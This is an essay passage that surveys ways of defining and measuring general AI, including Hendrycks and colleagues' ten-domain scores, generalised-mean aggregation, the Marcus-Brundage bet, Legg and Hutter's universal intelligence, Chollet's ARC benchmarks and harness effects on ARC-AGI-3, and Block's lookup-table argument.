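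To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at spotting rhymes also tend to be good at blending sounds into words, researchers infer that one ability contributes to both. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now draw on it.

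Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and made each worth up to ten points. By their definition, a system that scores 100 is an AGI. They left out movement and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's motors and sensors. The table shows an example of what each ability covers and the points they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

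| Domain | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
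| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage for 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into parts, each worth a set number of points. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned full points for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, half the points for induction, and none for the card-sorting task. In memory retrieval, both models came up with ideas quickly but earned none of the four points for accuracy because they often made things up. One example question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and to answer it well a model has to explain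 that he never fought there.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. They illustrate the tasks with examples and sometimes existing datasets, and expect evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. Anyone can grade a system by hand. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* reports 58% for GPT-5, so an early version of the paper seems to have given it one more point than the later one.

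In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone may have graded a newer model elsewhere, but the published 57% is for GPT-5, a system from August 2025, and is a poor guide to the models of 2026. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, which came out only two and a half years earlier, so an old score could be badly out of date.

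The zero for long-term memory depends partly on what counts as remembering. A model can hold a very long text in its context window, the material it can consider at one time, and it can search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts use a lot of computation and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking facts up in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure only how well it keeps track of information over time. They acknowledge that if a system may search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory, so they would give the human participants the same tools.

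Suppose an assistant writes notes after each conversation and consults them the next day. If it reliably recalls your name and preferences, Burnell and colleagues would probably give it credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might not, although a person who keeps a diary has a similar advantage.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues take the ordinary average of the ten domain scores, so a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%. A gain in one domain always offsets an equal loss in another.

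Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this allows strengths to hide a complete failure. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. For this system the product contains a zero, so the result is zero:

(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The geometric mean still lets abilities replace one another to some extent, because doubling one score makes up for halving another. But nothing makes up for a zero. Both rules belong to a family that Fourati uses, the generalised means:

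M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and the exponent p sets how far high scores can compensate for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

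The table shows what happens to the imaginary system if its memory improves and the other nine scores stay at 100%.

| Memory score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Gaining memory could turn an amnesiac system into a usable colleague, but it would barely raise the system's average score. The geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. It jumps from 0% to 63% when the memory score rises from 0% to 1%, a difference examiners can't reliably detect.

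Fourati avoids the collapse by replacing any zero with a floor of one millionth. The system in the example then scores about 25% instead of zero, but a floor of one thousandth would give it 50%. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which also depends on the choice of floor because GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage.

His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On the earlier version of the scores, this lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. He finds it encouraging that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark where its best version reached about 18%. This seems weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and a harder or easier benchmark would have given a different score.

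Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the problem. They use almost the same example, a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory, and say that it would be "functionally impaired" despite its high score. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total. This is good advice, but the definition is still incomplete, because it requires an AGI to score 100% on everything and the paper has no rule for deciding which systems below 100% are close.

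A stricter average might not provide one either, and brings back the coffee test's problem with disability. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing and could get a very low geometric mean. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. An inability to learn anything new seems much more serious, at least for a system that has to cope with unfamiliar work. Every rule in the table treats the two deficits alike, although a system may be able to make up for a lack of hearing but not for an inability to learn.

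### Eight tasks out of ten

Another way to combine results is to set a pass mark for each item and count the passes. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describe a bet of this kind, which they agreed to on December 30, 2024. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

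They expected ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks. Going by the order of their list, these are to follow a new film well enough to explain its plot and laugh in the right places, to answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text, to write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and to learn almost any new video game within hours. The next two, writing persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, require an expert. The last four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. These are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help, and to translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

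Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. They also tried to rule out a collection of narrow programs. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the bet allows some tailoring to each task within reasonable limits, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

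Only six tasks are below the highest level, so an AI that completes eight must complete at least two of the four hardest. Almost nobody could do that, and probably no one alive could do eight of the ten. The threshold is therefore far above the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues. It is looser in another respect, because a system could fail to follow a film or a novel, which most adults can do, and still pass by doing everything else. There are 56 combinations of at least eight tasks, so it is harder to prove that no AI could meet this requirement than to prove that none could have one particular ability.

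This rule also assumes that one ability can replace another. Any pass counts the same as any other, and scoring far above the pass mark earns nothing extra. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores would pass an "eight of ten" rule despite its amnesia. If the pass mark were 80%, a system that scored 79% in all ten domains would pass none of them.

No verdict on any of the tasks seems to have appeared. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. An outsider can't easily keep a running count, because the judges have broad discretion, may take months to decide, and will determine whether a task was technically feasible even if nobody had built a system for it. Some of the standards are clearer than others. Marcus and Brundage suggest testing the mathematical task on 20 papers from different areas and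 requiring success on all of them, but what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber" will depend on the judges' taste.

### Human abilities in a machine

A more basic problem with the long lists is that psychologists found the abilities on them by studying people. Factor analysis groups test scores by how they vary together within a population. If a population of machines took the same tests, the scores might form different groups, and abilities that are correlated in people might not be correlated in machines.

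GPT-5's scores suggest that some abilities that go together in people can be separate in a language model. It received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person's knowledge of mathematics is good evidence that they can remember new material, because learning calculus requires remembering earlier lessons. A language model learns mathematics during training and may then be unable to retain anything from its conversations.

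The same test can also measure different things in people and in language models. Remembering a short string of digits is difficult for people because they have to keep it in mind after it has gone. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so its task is closer to reading. GPT-4 earned full marks for this part of working memory but none for the parts that involve sound and pictures.

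Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which a variety of machine capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in training, and so with one another. This may mean only that larger models do better at most things, as the imaginary Kludge AI would with extra hardware. The correlations would not show that machine abilities divide into the same ten domains.

Defenders of the lists don't need machines' abilities to be structured like people's, however. If the question is whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, the theory is still useful as a catalogue of what to check. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this position. They call their list a starting point, and think it likely that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. This reply is sensible, but the century of research behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll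 theory is evidence about human minds, and can't by itself show that a machine with a high score will cope with tasks outside the test.

### Weights and leaked questions

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain ten points to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. How they divided the domains matters just as much. The same GPT-5 answers would score about 65% instead of 57% if we combined the three memory domains into one and averaged across the resulting eight domains. They would score about 47% if we instead combined knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into a single domain of school learning.

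Some conclusions hold under any choice of weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead. Nor could GPT-5 reach 100% under any weighting that counts memory storage. A score like 57% is useful for comparisons of this kind, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI, and the remaining points may be much harder to earn.

Published tests can also end up in training data, sometimes because a company wants a better score. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones, and treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability it tests. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions private and have an independent third party check the tasks and the results.

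Private questions protect the test, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to be more open, and they accept that different people will arrive at different scores. That flexibility may help the definition last longer than any fixed benchmark. But if someone gives a new model 75%, part of its lead over GPT-5 may come from the choice of questions or a more generous grader.

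## Mathematical measures of intelligence and learning

Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose ten domains and decide how much each should count. A formula that covered every possible task might make both choices unnecessary. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, worked on such a formula with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they first reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that many relied on terms that also needed defining. Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, but that requires a definition of abstract thinking. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

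### A sum over every environment

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent in turn replies with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rules for what earns a reward, so the same framework can describe a chess game, a maze or a job.

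In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If it guesses correctly, it keeps the dollar. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices this and changes its guess will earn more than one that doesn't.

The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, with more weight on the simpler ones:

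Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the score. π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

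The limit on total reward stops an endless game from producing an infinite score. It can also favour fast learners. If each round of the coin game offers half as much reward as the one before, and the rewards add up to 1, an agent that needs ten rounds to notice the bias has already played for more than 99.9% of the total.

Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Some preference among patterns is also unavoidable because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner beats any other on average if every possible pattern counts the same. Legg and Hutter chose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58.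 In their measure, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much.

Averaging over environments also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing it over if you say yes. An intelligent person will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern may therefore survive. A good measure should still favour the person who spotted it, because that ability helps in most environments.

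Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess. It would rank below a program that just keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, since such a program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter think this is the right order for a measure of general intelligence. Their formula places no restrictions on how an agent works inside, so it still defines intelligence by behaviour.

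### AIXI, the best possible agent

K(μ) alone makes the score impossible to calculate. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". Estimates can approach the right answer as computing time grows, but we can't tell how close they are. A tester could estimate the score, for example, by generating random programs, using each as an environment and averaging an agent's results.

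The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives the simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. Before each action, it works out everything that might follow in each remaining environment and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

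No computer can run AIXI, because it too depends on K. Even with the values of K, working through all the possible futures would take far too long. AIXI's first place is also not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. The choice of machine can change which agent scores higher.

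Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing elsewhere, while agent B earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two. On another machine, the first environment might take 3 bits to describe and the third only 1.

| | Weight on the original machine | Weight on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
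| First environment | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second environment | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third environment | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| **Agent A's score** | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **Agent B's score** | **0.375** | **0.75** |

A is more intelligent than B on the original machine, but B scores six times as high as A on the other machine, even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine, but they thought the dependence was slight. A program that lets one machine imitate another has some fixed length, so switching machines can add at most that many bits to any description. They argued that this number is small for reasonable machines, but an interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes thousands of bits. Even a few bits matter because K is in the exponent of an environment's weight. A difference of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking above, and a difference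 of ten can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter later showed how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They proved that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score if the score uses a different machine from the one AIXI uses, and that any agent a computer can run comes arbitrarily close to the highest score on some machine. For example, if a machine described the first of the three environments in 1 bit and the others in 11 and 12, agent A would get more than 99% of the available reward despite failing in the other two.

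*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that prediction avoids this problem because, when a system only has to predict the next digit of a computable sequence, changing the machine changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. The difference seems to be that a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose the choice of machine makes AIXI treat it as very likely that any movement leads to zero reward forever. If sitting still gives even a small reward, AIXI may sit still indefinitely and never find out that moving was safe.

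*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the obvious solution, agreeing on a natural machine, only replaces one choice of machine with another. For example, a machine could count as natural if a short program on some standard machine can imitate it and a short program on it can imitate the standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, gets the higher score whichever machine is chosen, just as GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under any weighting of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Most pairs of agents probably can't be ranked this way, because each will do better than the other in some environments.

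*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that simple environments dominate the score. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. A kitchen, an office or a language would presumably take far more. Two agents could therefore differ enormously in everything people care about and still have nearly the same universal intelligence. A defender could reply that whatever makes an agent good at exploiting simple patterns will usually help with complicated ones. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the formula doesn't guarantee. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments, but it also objects to the weights, rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for this particular formula.

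Even a perfect version of the measure would not set the minimum score for AGI. To set one, someone would have to work out the score of a human being.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, abandoned the goal of a universal measure. He argued that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, and that human intelligence should be the benchmark for general AI. He also thought that researchers had been measuring skill when they should have measured how efficiently a system acquires it.

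Suppose a program multiplies two-digit numbers by looking up each product in a table of 8,100 entries. It never makes a mistake with these, but it fails on all three-digit numbers. If its owner adds another 810,000 entries, the program becomes much more skilful by any test of three-digit multiplication, but it still can't do anything that nobody entered in advance. A less crude system can gain skill in a similar way, from enough training data or from a programmer who writes the solution into it. Chollet concluded that we can learn little about a system's intelligence from its high skill at any number of tasks unless we know what it took to produce that skill.

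His definition has three parts besides the scope of tasks. Priors are what the system has before it starts on a task, such as built-in knowledge. Experience is the practice or data it gets on that task. Difficulty of generalisation is how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. Someone who learnt to drive on dry roads faces a harder generalisation on ice than on another dry road. In rough outline:

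efficiency = skill reached × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

If two systems start with similar priors and get similar practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) describes this measure of intelligence as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required, and adds that this makes general intelligence a matter of degree.

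The idea that intelligence is the ability to learn is older than AI. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but can do much less. Chollet's definition favours the child, at least if the child starts with less knowledge. By the same reasoning, an experienced surgeon who learns new techniques slowly might count as less intelligent than a quick student, even if the surgeon solves harder problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right about how people ordinarily use the word, though Chollet, like Boring, could reply that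 he wanted to define something narrower.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's exact definition relies on the same theory of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, and nobody knows how to count the priors that evolution gave a human baby. For a practical test, he designed puzzles that need very little prior knowledge and allow very little practice. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The rule might be that objects fall to the bottom, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next, so memorising old answers should not help.

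ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, a general model from July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, the researcher Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 without internet access, as its makers announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

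Narrow systems can also do well on the early puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, small by current standards, that learnt only from ARC data. Its engineers designed it for two-dimensional grids and trained it on altered copies of the examples. It solved roughly 76% of the public puzzles, with training and testing together taking about four hours on a single chip. Under Chollet's definition, this result does not require general intelligence, because the engineers supplied useful priors and plenty of relevant experience. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

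ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Nobody explains the rules, names the objects or states the goal. The player has to try actions, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

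The score depends on how many actions the machine needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the examiner divides the human's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine gets 25% for that level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns nothing extra, and later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

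The meaning of a 100% score depends on the human baseline. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, which would be easier to match. Under either definition, an ordinary player can score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, which is about the score for taking 44% more actions than the baseline on every level.

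### Astra's two scores

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on games outside the public set, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that feeds a model the test and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget their reasoning after every move and have only their notes to work from.

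OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness threw away its models' private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

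Even so, TNW's title overstates the case. Sol had the benefit of the same two kinds of settings in OpenAI's own test and still reached only 38.3%, on public games that seem to have been easier for it than the unpublished ones. Most of the gap between that score and 99.9% must come from the model. Astra also scored much higher than Sol when both used the Standard harness.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer scores that accompanied the competition results of December 4. The table lists them beside the earlier scores. Sol's scores are for the public games, so they are useful only for comparing its two harnesses.

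| Model | Standard or official harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

If Faisal's figures are right, the choice of harness can change how the models rank. Fable 5.2 leads under standard conditions, but two rivals score higher with their own companies' settings than Fable 5.2 does without such settings.

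ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies and the adapter shows what a model can do when people use it as its maker intended. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with humans, since human players remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

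In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but rejects a harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. Such a harness can fail on unfamiliar games. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. Zeng and colleagues used a less specialised harness, in which models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens. It reached about 99% on the public games in their own unverified test, but they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, so the figure is not comparable with a single run.

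### What a perfect score leaves out

Astra finished the games, and in the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and it acknowledges that Astra did not. In its notes, Astra invented an algebraic shorthand for the objects in a game and the moves it planned. These results are good evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game quickly.

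The score is weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it measures only one of the inputs in his definition, experience within a game, which it counts in actions. It ignores what the model learned in training, and a developer could pay for a great deal of that. Human players also bring years of experience, including with other video games, but nobody prepared them for this particular format.

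Opus 5 may owe some of its skill at learning new games to training on similar ones. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and that its lead was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same kind, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, Chollet's warning that skill can come from large amounts of training data rather than intelligence also applies to the skill of learning new games.

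OpenAI's launch announcement presented a score of 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling and quoted ARC Prize's praise for the result. ARC Prize also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which was consistent with its statement when it launched the games that saturating them would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games sample only a small part of that. Their rules are deterministic, their goals are fixed, and a player who finds the goal can't be wrong about whether it was worth pursuing.

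ARC Prize uses each version of the test to look for things that people still learn more easily than machines. A low score can reveal such a gap, but a high score doesn't rule out gaps on other tasks. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

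## Defining general intelligence by what goes on inside

When a model finishes an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person, we can't tell from its score whether it worked out the rules or had practised on something very similar. Chollet's efficiency measure is meant to allow for what a system knew beforehand, but it sets no conditions on how the system learns. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no behaviour is enough by itself, and that a definition of general intelligence therefore has to set such conditions.

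*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the disagreement by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. If Peter coughs and stays in bed to get out of school, a friend can sensibly say he is faking, because a real cold has a hidden cause. But if Pietro has talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is faking his fluency to win a scholarship. People who define intelligence by behaviour think it is like fluency, while their opponents think it requires something inside, as a cold requires a germ. The opponents have found it much easier to argue that this inner property must exist than to agree on what it is.

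### The lookup-table machine

Shieber considers Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the strongest case against purely behavioural tests. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the argument in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

He began by repairing the definition he wanted to attack. He dropped the human judge, who might be too gullible or too prejudiced, and asked only that a system's replies be sensible. He also asked for a capacity to reply sensibly, because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, still has that capacity without showing it. On the repaired definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything that anyone might say. This avoids most of the older objections to behaviourism, since it is hard to see how someone unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block then described a machine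 that does so:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
2. A large and clever team could in principle write down every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the whole collection. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It repeats this search after every new sentence.
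4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the interrogator says for an hour, so it satisfies the definition.
5. But all it does is search and copy. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in the replies belongs to the programmers.
6. A capacity for sensible behaviour is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

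The machine would have to store an enormous number of strings. With 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30^500, or about 4 × 10^738, strings of 500 characters, which is about 100 words. Most of these are gibberish, but Block considered a rough estimate that counted only meaningful sentences and still gave 10^1500 strings for an hour's test. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Nor do we need a better definition to reject a bad one, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having another to replace it.

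Block rejects the objection that every AI system owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argues that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is not our parents'. In the lookup-table machine, however, a programmer thought of each pun in advance, for the exact conversation in which it appears. Block compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of how well he can play.

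Block also extends the argument beyond conversation. If a robot's senses deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time, programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for every possible sequence of signals. Such a robot could pass the coffee test, or any other test of behaviour that ends after a fixed time.

### How long a memorising machine could last

Shieber asked how long a conversation would have to be to rule out a machine like this, given that it must fit inside the universe. He assumed the machine could store one bit in every region about 10^−35 metres across, the smallest scale at which storage seems to make physical sense, and found that the universe could then hold fewer than 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, because much of any sentence is predictable, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible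 conversations. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are too many conversations for the universe to store. A person speaking at a normal rate says that many words in less than a minute.

The limit is even lower because a machine as large as the universe could not fetch a reply from its far side in time. Shieber (2014) calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* that, with this correction, a memorising machine could last about 27 seconds. One with a radius of a mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

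This leaves the possibility that the machine has stored only some conversations and the judge happened to choose those. Shieber deals with this by sampling, as a pollster would. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all conversations would have about a one in 500 chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 chosen at random. But real judges don't choose at random. Many of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, which a builder could easily have predicted.

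The same arithmetic applies to LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model that did about as well as the human witnesses in some of Jones and Bergen's games. It has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. At 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits. A lookup table of that size would run out of stored conversations after roughly 43 characters, or about nine words, so the model can't be looking up whole conversations.

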